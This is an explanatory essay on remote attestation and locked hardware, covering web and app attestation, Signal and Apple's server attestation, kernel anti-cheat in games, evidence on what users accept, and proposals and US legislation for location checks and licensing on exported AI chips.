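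The same dispute has arisen over the EU's age-verification app, which lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or birth date. The first Android version used Play Integrity, but the developers called this use a demonstration, according to heise online's *Too much Google*. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) quotes a maintainer as saying the project can't drop hardware attestation, which is meant to stop people copying a proof of age to other devices. The specification leaves stricter checks of the phone to whoever deploys the app, as the *Production hardening guide* confirms.

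Binding a proof to a hardware key doesn't require anyone to approve the whole operating system, so the stricter checks matter more than key binding to owners of unusual phones. Providers should issue proofs only to apps on the Commission's list, so independent programmers can publish a modified version of the app, but it may not work with the real service.

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A page would have requested a token from the browser, which would have obtained it from an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The token would have shown whether the attester trusted the device and browser, and the website would have decided how to respond. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising clicks, stolen accounts and cheating in online games.

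The engineers saw that websites might turn away every browser without a token. As a remedy, they considered a holdback, in which attesters would deliberately give no answer for a small share of visitors. If the share were 5%, a shop that refused everyone without a token would lose one in 20 of its ordinary customers, so it would need another way to admit them, which a new browser could also use. But the engineers had not committed to the holdback, and some websites wanted an answer for every visitor.

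Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers and the EFF. They feared that websites would require browsers approved by a few large companies, which would make it harder to start a new browser or run an unusual operating system. Critics also expected websites to use the check against ad blockers, although the engineers had written that it should not interfere with browser extensions. These fears were more credible because Chrome had roughly two-thirds of the browser market and Google earned most of its money from advertising.

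On 2 November 2023 Google announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal, citing feedback. It planned a narrower check for video and audio players inside Android apps. Unlike a single bank, Google needed other browser makers to cooperate to make its check a web standard, and they had publicly refused.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had already brought a form of attestation to the web in 2022, with little protest. Its Private Access Tokens let iPhone and Mac users skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. When a website asks for a token, Apple checks that the request comes from a genuine device with an Apple account in good standing. A separate company, such as Cloudflare, then issues the token.

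The issuer signs the token without seeing it. With the toy RSA keys used earlier (33 and 3 public, 7 private), the signature on 4 was 16. Suppose the phone now wants a signature on a token with the value 4:

1. The phone picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the third power, which gives 8.
2. It multiplies 4 by 8 and sends the result, 32, to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 32 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is also 32.
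4. The phone divides 32 by its random number and gets 16, the correct signature on 4.

The issuer has seen only 32, so if it later sees the token 4 with the signature 16, it can't tell which phone the token came from. Apple knows the device but not the website, and the website receives only confirmation that the visitor passed.

This protects privacy better than a signed report about the visitor's software, but Apple still decides which devices can get a token. The main reason for the calmer reaction was probably that websites still offered everyone else a CAPTCHA. Apple's smaller share of the browser market also helped, since few websites could do without other visitors. Either condition could change. In *Attestation News*, Tsai (2026) quotes a post in which GrapheneOS warns that Google intends to bring attestation to the web in the same way. Tsai also quotes a developer who welcomes the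 arrival of App Attest in macOS 27 because it will help him block everything except his own app from his servers.

### When the user checks the server

Remote attestation can also protect users from a company. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Phones use one to protect cryptographic keys, and a company can use one to limit what its staff can see.

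In 2017 the messaging service Signal began using Intel's SGX to find out which of a person's contacts also use Signal. The search runs inside an enclave, an area of memory that SGX shields. Before the app sends any phone numbers, it checks a signed report to make sure that the enclave contains the expected program. Sending hashes of the numbers would not have hidden them, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that hashes ten million a second can try them all in under 17 minutes.

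Signal publishes the program's source code, so outsiders can compile it and compare its hash with the one the app accepts. The enclave encrypts its memory, but someone who controls the server could still see which parts of it the program reads. Signal's first version therefore read its whole list of users for every batch of searches, so that the pattern of reads would not reveal whose number it had found.

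Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple publishes copies of that software for researchers to inspect, and says that the servers delete the request after answering. If Apple wrote a version that stored requests, phones would not send requests to it unless Apple listed it in the log, where researchers could find it. Users still have to trust the phone software that does this check, which Apple also writes.

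Cloud companies sell a more general service, known as confidential computing. Suppose a hospital wants to analyze patient records with an AI model on rented computers. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD, along with Nvidia's AI chips since the H100, can shield the work and attest to which software is running. The hospital releases the key to the records only after checking the attestation report. An AI company can also put its model on the hospital's own computers and release the model's key only to approved software, which would let the hospital use the model but not copy it.

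In both cases, the chip reports what is running to a remote party, which decides what to accept. A bank uses the report to limit what its customer can run, while Signal's app uses it to limit what Signal can run. Schoen's owner override would have ended both uses, because whoever ran Signal's server could have made it report a program it was not running. The case for attestation is therefore stronger now than in 2003, when few people could use it to check a company.

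But companies usually have more power than their customers to set the rules. Signal and Apple chose to let users check their servers, but most companies offer nothing similar. A customer whose bank requires proof of what software her phone runs can't demand proof of how the bank handles her data in return.

### Extracted keys and unplayable discs

All these uses assume that nobody can extract an attestation key from the hardware. Anyone who has such a key can sign a report that describes approved software while running something else. In 2018 researchers extracted attestation keys from mainstream Intel processors. Intel responded with updates and new keys, and changed the design of later processors. In 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines extracted keys from current server processors. Intel and AMD said their designs did not promise protection against that kind of attack.

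Their answer is reasonable if the cloud company guards its buildings and the customer is mainly worried about hackers. It helps less if the customer distrusts the cloud company, whose staff can reach the machines. Apple tries to reduce this risk by inspecting its servers before they go into use and by making it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a particular server. Google's check has a similar weakness, because someone who takes a key from one phone can use it to vouch for others until Google notices and revokes it.

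SGX was also used to protect films. The licensing rules for 4K Blu-ray discs required PCs to protect playback in hardware, and PC player software used SGX to do this, much as Microsoft had planned for films under Palladium. Intel then left SGX out of its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation in 2021, though it kept the feature in server chips. Newer PCs could not play the discs with licensed software, even if they had a suitable drive and a fast enough processor, although unauthorized copies of the films would play on any PC. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, advised customers who wanted to keep watching 4K discs to stay with an older processor.

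## What users accept: kernel-level anti-cheat and other evidence

A bank that uses remote attestation receives a short report on its customer's phone. Some online games require far more access. To play *Valorant*, a shooting game from Riot Games, PC owners must install Vanguard, a monitor that runs in the Windows kernel and has access to everything on the machine. Millions of people play games with monitors like this. If players understand what these monitors do and accept them willingly, the critics of locked computers have misjudged what many owners want.

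### Why the monitor runs in the kernel

The most popular cheats in shooting games are wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, and aimbots, which aim for the player. A game's server can reject impossible requests, such as one for endless ammunition, but it can do much less about a wallhack. The player's PC has to store the opponents' approximate positions to draw them, and the cheat reads those positions from the PC's memory.

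A cheat in the kernel can read the game's memory and feed false answers to an anti-cheat program outside the kernel. Cheat makers get around the signature check on kernel drivers by loading a signed driver that has a security flaw, perhaps one for an old keyboard, and using the flaw to insert their own code. Koskinas, writing for Riot's anti-cheat team in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, says that hundreds of such drivers exist. Microsoft can't block many of them without disabling hardware that people still use.

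An anti-cheat driver that starts with the game may load after the flawed driver has been used and unloaded. Vanguard's driver therefore starts with Windows and watches for drivers on a blocklist. If one loads, Vanguard shuts down, and the game won't run until the owner restarts the PC. This approach has become more useful as people write their own cheats with AI coding tools, because Riot can watch the few ways into the kernel even if it hasn't seen a particular cheat before.

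Riot said in 2020 that the kernel driver for Vanguard, its anti-cheat software, sent the company no information and that scans ran only during play, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant's always-on anti-cheat system*. Many players still objected. Other popular games already had kernel drivers, and PC Gamer's *The controversy over Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat software, explained* attributes the protest partly to Vanguard starting with Windows. Engadget reported that Vanguard also crashed some PCs and blocked harmless software.

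In 2026 Riot began to let some players run Vanguard only while they play. Recent versions of Windows 11 add every driver that loads to a running hash in the TPM, so Vanguard can check that record when the game starts. The PC also needs Secure Boot and several other protections. About 35% of players already had PCs that qualified. These players can stop Vanguard from running all the time, but only by relying on the kind of hardware record that critics of trusted computing opposed in 2003.

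The TPM also helps Riot ban cheaters. *Valorant* is free, so a banned cheater can return with a new account. If Riot banned the TPM's endorsement key, the cheater would have to replace the chip, or the whole processor if the TPM is inside it. Riot requires suspicious accounts to use a TPM inside the processor, because a separate one can cost as little as $5. Such a ban relies on recognizing a PC by its endorsement key, which the Trusted Computing Group built two systems to stop services from doing.

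### Secure Boot as a condition of play

EA's *Secure Boot Information* (2025) made Secure Boot compulsory for *Battlefield 6* on PCs to stop cheats that, like bootkits, load while Windows is starting. The game's technical director, Christian Buhl, has said he wishes the rule weren't necessary, because it keeps some people from playing. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released a month later, in November 2025, requires both Secure Boot and a TPM. Its publisher, Activision, checks the PC through a Microsoft attestation service, so a cheat can't pass just by altering what Windows reports.

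### Effects on cheating

EA estimates that the share of *Battlefield 6* matches with at least one cheater fell from 6.9% to about 2% during the game's public tests, while the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. EA_Leeuw, one of the company's community managers, posted that the estimate was again about 2% in the week after launch. Windows Central estimated from EA's graph that the share rose slightly in the following month, to between 2.3% and 2.5%.

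Secure Boot may not account for much of this result, because EA was also improving its detection during the same tests. EA's anti-cheat software had reportedly halved the share of matches affected by cheating in the earlier *Battlefield 2042*, which did not require Secure Boot (Overclock3D's *EA mandates Secure Boot for Battlefield 6 alongside Javelin Anticheat*).

Riot says 0.7% of ranked matches in its two main PC games have a cheater. EA's figure is 2%, but Riot's rate per player could still be higher because its matches are smaller. If each affected match has one cheater, 0.7% of ten-player matches means one cheater for about every 1,430 player slots, while 2% of 64-player matches means one for every 3,200. Both companies can count only the cheaters they find, and both published their figures while defending unpopular requirements.

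Cheat prices provide independent evidence. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran 14 experiments on each of 11 shooting games to see which kinds of tampering the games' anti-cheat software stopped. They compared the results with prices on 21 websites that sell cheats. Cheats cost more for games with stronger defenses, with a correlation of 0.948 (1 is a perfect match). The researchers also followed nine sites for 37 days to see how often the sellers listed their cheats as working.

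| Game | Main anti-cheat on the PC | Average time cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel, with the game | 69.8% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel, with the game | 72.4% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Outside the kernel | 73.8% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Outside the kernel | 86.2% |

Kernel access does not fully explain how well the games' anti-cheat systems performed. *Overwatch 2* did better in the experiments than *Warzone*, whose kernel driver missed every attack on the kernel. The study also covered only eleven games and left out detection on the games' servers.

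The market for cheats is big enough to keep their makers working. Collins and colleagues estimated sales from 80 sites by assuming that between 0.7% and 4% of visits led to a purchase, as in ordinary online shops. A site with 100,000 visits a month and a price of $50 would then earn between $35,000 and $200,000 a month, and all 80 sites together would earn between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. Court records from one seller showed more sales of one cheat than the upper estimate, so the true total may be higher.

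Every game in the study had cheats for sale, but anti-cheat software, unlike copy protection on a film, can still be useful after some people break it. Each cheater needs a cheat that currently works, and some people will give up if it costs $100 a month and works half the time. The study did not measure how many do.

### Harms to players and to other people

*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) scored four anti-cheat programs on seven traits of rootkits, such as hiding from other software and being hard to remove. It classed a program as rootkit-like if it had at least four of them. FACEIT, which runs competitive matches for *Counter-Strike* and other games, scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two.

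The scale is crude. All four programs got a point for disguising their code, which plenty of harmless software does too, and none interfered with network traffic. FACEIT's instruction to players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that keeps unauthorized code out of the kernel, is more worrying than the scores. Riot now requires the same feature for its part-time mode.

Criminals can also use an anti-cheat driver against people who have never played the game or agreed to install the driver. In July 2022 attackers inside an organization's network installed the signed anti-cheat driver from *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game. They used a flaw in it to shut down the antivirus software and then encrypted files for ransom. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* explains that the victim did not need to have the game, since the attackers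 brought the driver with them. A programmer had reported the flaw to the developer, miHoYo, which had not treated it as a vulnerability. A corrected driver would not have been enough, because Windows would still have accepted the old one until somebody revoked or blocked it.

Kernel software can also do great damage by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that companies use to detect intruders. The software's kernel driver tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows on an estimated 8.5 million PCs, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand, often after finding a long BitLocker recovery key. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. An anti-cheat driver that loads at start-up could fail in the same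 way on millions of home PCs, whose owners have no technical staff to repair them.

### An alternative for Linux

Many games with kernel anti-cheat don't run on Linux. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) proposes replacing the anti-cheat driver with remote attestation. Linux can add a hash of each program and library it loads to a TPM register, and the game's server would check these hashes and admit only players whose software is all on its approved list. The first check takes about 15 seconds and later ones about three.

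The prototype caught all 500 of the developers' tampering attempts, but these were limited to five kinds it was designed to catch, such as replacing the game's file. In a separate test, two attacks that changed the game's memory after it started both succeeded. This is a serious gap because wallhacks and aimbots usually work by reading or changing memory. The developers also did not test any commercial cheats.

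Gedela and Yaswanth admit that their design conflicts with the way many people use Linux, and they call this conflict the greatest non-technical obstacle to attestation on open systems. Enthusiasts compile their own kernels and add their own signing keys. The server would have to reject both, because a player who controls the kernel can make it record false hashes. An owner override would defeat the system for the same reason. The proposal would give players more privacy than Vanguard does, because it would not search their memory, but less freedom to change the operating system.

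### Willingness, inattention and lack of choice

The number of people who install monitoring software can't show why they installed it. Some want it, some don't notice it, and some dislike it but see no other way to play.

*Counter-Strike* provides the best evidence that some players want strict monitoring. Its own anti-cheat software runs outside the kernel, and players need nothing else to use the official servers. Some still sign up for FACEIT, whose anti-cheat software has the highest rootkit score in Dorner and Klausner's study, partly to meet fewer cheaters. They may also want its rankings and leagues, so the evidence is not conclusive.

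A 2018 survey of 9,436 adults in six countries found that 77% of online players would be likely to stop playing a game if they thought others were cheating. Irdeto, which owns the anti-cheat company Denuvo, paid for the survey. The answer shows how much players dislike cheating, but not what they would install to prevent it. In May 2020 the developers of *Doom Eternal* added Denuvo's kernel anti-cheat to the game, which most people had bought to play alone. Players protested, and within a week the developers promised to remove it. The protest suggests that players expect some benefit in return for being monitored.

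Other players may not know what they have installed. Vanguard is noticeable because it requires a restart and puts an icon on the taskbar, but most kernel anti-cheat starts quietly with the game. Alangari and Alharbi's *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) cites a legal analysis that found most games' policies mention anti-cheat only vaguely and do not disclose that it loads in the kernel. Clearer wording might not help much. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students joined a fictitious social network, and 98% missed a clause that took their first-born child as payment.

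Gedela and Yaswanth write that Windows players accept the risks of kernel anti-cheat because they "have no choice". This is too strong for a new game, which nobody needs the way they need a bank account. The claim is closer to the truth for *League of Legends*, where Riot introduced Vanguard in May 2024. Some players had spent years and a lot of money on accounts they could not take elsewhere, and their friends were on the same servers. Switching to console games would avoid the kernel driver, but a console runs only software its maker has approved.

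EA's figures for Secure Boot have a similar limitation. The rise to 92.5% shows that most players were able and willing to change a setting to play, but not that they thought the change was a good idea. It may also leave out people who gave up. Another 1.5% of PC players could not turn Secure Boot on.

### Evidence from phones and PCs

Apple submitted its own customer surveys in its court case with Epic Games. In most countries, at least half of buyers said security and privacy were important to their purchase. Apple treated this as support for its control of apps, but a buyer could want encryption and prompt updates and still want a second app store. A better study would offer people the same phone with and without a setting that allows outside apps, tell them the measured risk, and see how much more they would pay for the version they prefer.

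People also act less cautiously than their answers suggest. In the 2011 study *It's All About the Benjamins*, Nicolas Christin and other researchers offered internet users money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. When the offer was one cent, 22% of those who saw it ran the program, and when it was a dollar, 43% did. This supports the argument that many owners will install dangerous software if given a reason, but it doesn't show that they would want a company to stop them.

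The low use of alternative app stores on European iPhones may partly reflect the difficulty of installing them, not just contentment with Apple's store. Epic reported in 2025 that about 65% of people who started to install its store on an iPhone gave up. After Apple shortened the process and softened its warnings, the figure fell to about 25%. Epic has an interest in the result, but if its figures are roughly right, many of those who gave up before the change wanted the store and disliked the procedure.

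Sales figures are even harder to interpret. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, while Fairphone, which lets owners unlock the bootloader, sells around 100,000 phones. The bootloader is one of dozens of differences between the phones, and most buyers have probably never heard of bootloader unlocking. The comparison does show that few people care enough about unlocking to give up the other things they like in an iPhone.

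Windows S mode comes closer to a fair test, because the same PC can be locked or open. It runs only apps from Microsoft's store, and owners can leave it for free but can't go back. In 2018 the journalist Brad Sams published internal Microsoft figures for PCs from other manufacturers. About 60% of owners had stayed in S mode, and of those who left, 60% did so within a day, or about 24% of all owners. Those who stayed may have liked the protection, never needed another program, or not known that they could leave.

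People seldom turn on optional protections either. In the second half of 2020, only 2.3% of active Twitter accounts had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2021 Google automatically turned on a similar protection for more than 150 million people, and reported that half as many of their accounts were hijacked. Most people seem to keep whatever setting they are given, so a large number of users on a locked default is weak evidence of what they would choose.

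Apple's Lockdown Mode, which blocks most message attachments and some web features, is a poor measure of demand for a different reason. Apple designed it for the few people governments might attack with expensive spyware and tells everyone else they are unlikely to need it, so low use would mean that customers had followed its advice.

Protests give better evidence of strong objections, though not of how many people share them. In May 2013 Microsoft announced the Xbox One, a console that was going to require an internet connection every 24 hours and limit the resale of games. It dropped both rules within a month, before the console went on sale. Sony had already promised that its PlayStation 4 would have neither, so unhappy customers could buy that instead. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service.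 Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material. Apple delayed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022, although most iPhone owners had probably never expressed a view.

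## 2022–2026: controls in AI chips and proposals to oversee computation

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evaded the rules, and researchers and legislators began to plan chips that would report their location, prove what they had computed or stop working without a license. These plans rely on the same signatures and attestation reports that banks and game companies already use, but they would restrict owners who run data centers, including some governments.

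### Why governments want control over AI chips

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, while a supplier can withhold a chip. A few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. As of 2023, high-end AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule could cover them without affecting ordinary computers.

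Regulators also treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of what it can do. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Developers supply these figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

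The export rules have a similar gap, because a chip sold legally to Malaysia can end up in China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import chips into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. It cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. Earlier that year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that in December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that dealt in at least $160 million of restricted chips and falsified the shipping papers.

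### Checking a chip's location

Satellite positioning doesn't work well for this purpose, since the signals seldom get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. The usual proposal measures how quickly a chip answers a message. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in southern Malaysia:

1. A server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds, and returns the signature.
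3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the two messages together travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an exchange with a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight link. If a smuggler used a device in Malaysia to forward the number to Shenzhen, the delay would only increase.

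The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't pass the test by slowing the reply, but an honest owner with a congested network may fail it. A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, which does not rule out China, so somebody would have to repeat the test or visit.

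Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even tiny delays affect the result. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reveal that an owner had passed the chip to another company across town.

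Anyone who extracts the chip's private key can copy the key to a small computer in Malaysia, which will then reply in place of the chip in Shenzhen. Owners can also keep a smuggled chip offline, in which case the missing reply would show that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

Cost is a weaker objection, because the estimates are small next to the value of the smuggled chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari quotes a lower estimate of several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years.

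### Checking what a chip has computed

A location check does not show who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent chips abroad without importing any components, and several Chinese AI companies have done this. Enforcing a limit on AI training would require evidence of what the chips are computing.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a trusted execution environment that can provide attestation by signing a report on the software it runs. In principle, a developer could use this to show a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had stayed below a limit on training, without revealing the model. A large training run uses thousands of AI chips, however, and Ansari wrote in April 2026, relying on a 2025 report, that the trusted execution environment did not yet cover work spread over several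 chips.

Another method relies on the developer's records. During training, a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, change step by step. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats the training for a random sample of intervals and compares the results with the saved copies. If the records for a tenth of the intervals are false, checking 10 intervals gives a 65% chance of catching at least one false record, and checking 30 gives a 96% chance. But correct records of one training run don't rule out a second, undeclared run, so the inspector would also have to account for the time of every chip.

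### Licenses to run and guarantee processors

Unlike the plans described so far, which produce evidence, offline licensing would restrict the chip itself. The chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs that number together with an allowance of operations. The chip checks the signature with a public key fixed in its silicon. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license. The chip then counts down the allowance as it works. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, an allowance of 7.8 × 10^21 would last 90 days. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or, in one version, slows to 1% of its normal speed.

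A chip that needs a license stops when none arrives, so a smuggler could not avoid the control by keeping the chip offline. James Petrie, a computer security researcher, has designed a version with thousands of small licensing circuits spread over the chip, each controlling something the chip can't work without. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit is enough once designers add protection against attacks that disturb the voltage or measure the power a circuit uses.

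The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA paid Petrie and others to study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt them, keep records and sign statements about them. The processors in a data center could pool their records to confirm that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

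If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want this circuit to be self-contained, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large training run unless the developer tests the model along the way. The rules are software, so someone must have the power to change them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, and suggest options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. They also suggest that the processor could stop the chip if its owner has not installed an update for, say, three months. That would get security fixes installed promptly and give whoever writes the updates the same power as a licensing authority.

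### Which of these exist

Ansari's review sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Some examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure counting of operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, hardware off-switches |
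| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, built-in limits on connecting chips |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are in the lower half. For example, the H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner with access to the firmware might falsify the counts. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant" of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

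Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, when the review appeared, it would have its full effect between late 2031 and 2034. By then the United States and its allies may no longer control the chip supply, because China is investing heavily in its own chip factories.

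### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version on 15 May, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. According to its findings, in the text published by the House Select Committee on China, the industry could also benefit, because detecting smuggling could let the government allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks.

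Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to Congress that month objecting to "burdensome" tracking and asking for a feasibility study. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that its exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the government would spend about $12 million carrying out the bill through 2031.

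The revised bill is looser than the first. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. This can be software, firmware or hardware, or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's site.
- Also within a year, it must write a rule for reporting chips whose mechanism can't confirm that they are where they should be, and any signs of tampering.
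- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms, and it then has up to two more years to require them.

Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects that stronger mechanisms might not arrive for four years and argues that inspectors should come without warning. An owner who knows the date of an audit could borrow chips to replace missing ones. The criticism is fair, though the bill lets the Commerce Department act sooner and choose stricter inspections. None of the provisions Rehman quotes requires an off-switch.

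### Nvidia's refusal and China's suspicion

Many people in Beijing and at Nvidia treated tracking and off-switches in AI chips as one subject. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules, had a backdoor. The regulator referred to American calls for tracking in AI chips but published no evidence of a backdoor. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

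Nvidia answered within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also said that the Clipper chip of the 1990s had created weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

Clipper's best-known flaw does not quite support this, because it let users escape the wiretap while keeping the encryption. The reaction of buyers is a closer parallel, since Clipper had little appeal outside the United States and Nvidia feared the same response from its foreign customers. Transformer reports a related worry that customers who distrust tracked American chips might turn to Huawei's.

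Nvidia's arguments apply better to off-switches than to location checks. Software experts told Reuters that a location check need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder. Nvidia had also made an exception for software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". By December 2025 it had developed software of this kind that could show where a chip was (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025)). The company said the software was optional, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

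### Nvidia's change of course

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence software would become compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays to assess location. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the system can use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

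The announcement followed a month of scandal. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

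In mid-November the Commerce Department had also issued a rule on remote access. Companies now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia chips in Malaysia. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" and delaying customers who had already passed background checks, but he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

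Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is modest compared with the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for sale to Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, though none of those had shipped by then. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement or disclosed any penalty for customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

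Some of Nvidia's customers must now accept, as a condition of business, software that the company described as optional a year earlier. They still know about it and agree to it, so Nvidia can say that it has kept to its principle. The Trusted Computing Group's chip was optional in a similar sense, and Schoen warned in 2003 that people would have to use it once the services they needed required it.

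### Whether the bill has passed

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Senate put the act in its version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders then agreed to include it in the final version. The act changed little in the negotiations. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote in early December 2026 that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, had approved it on 3 December.

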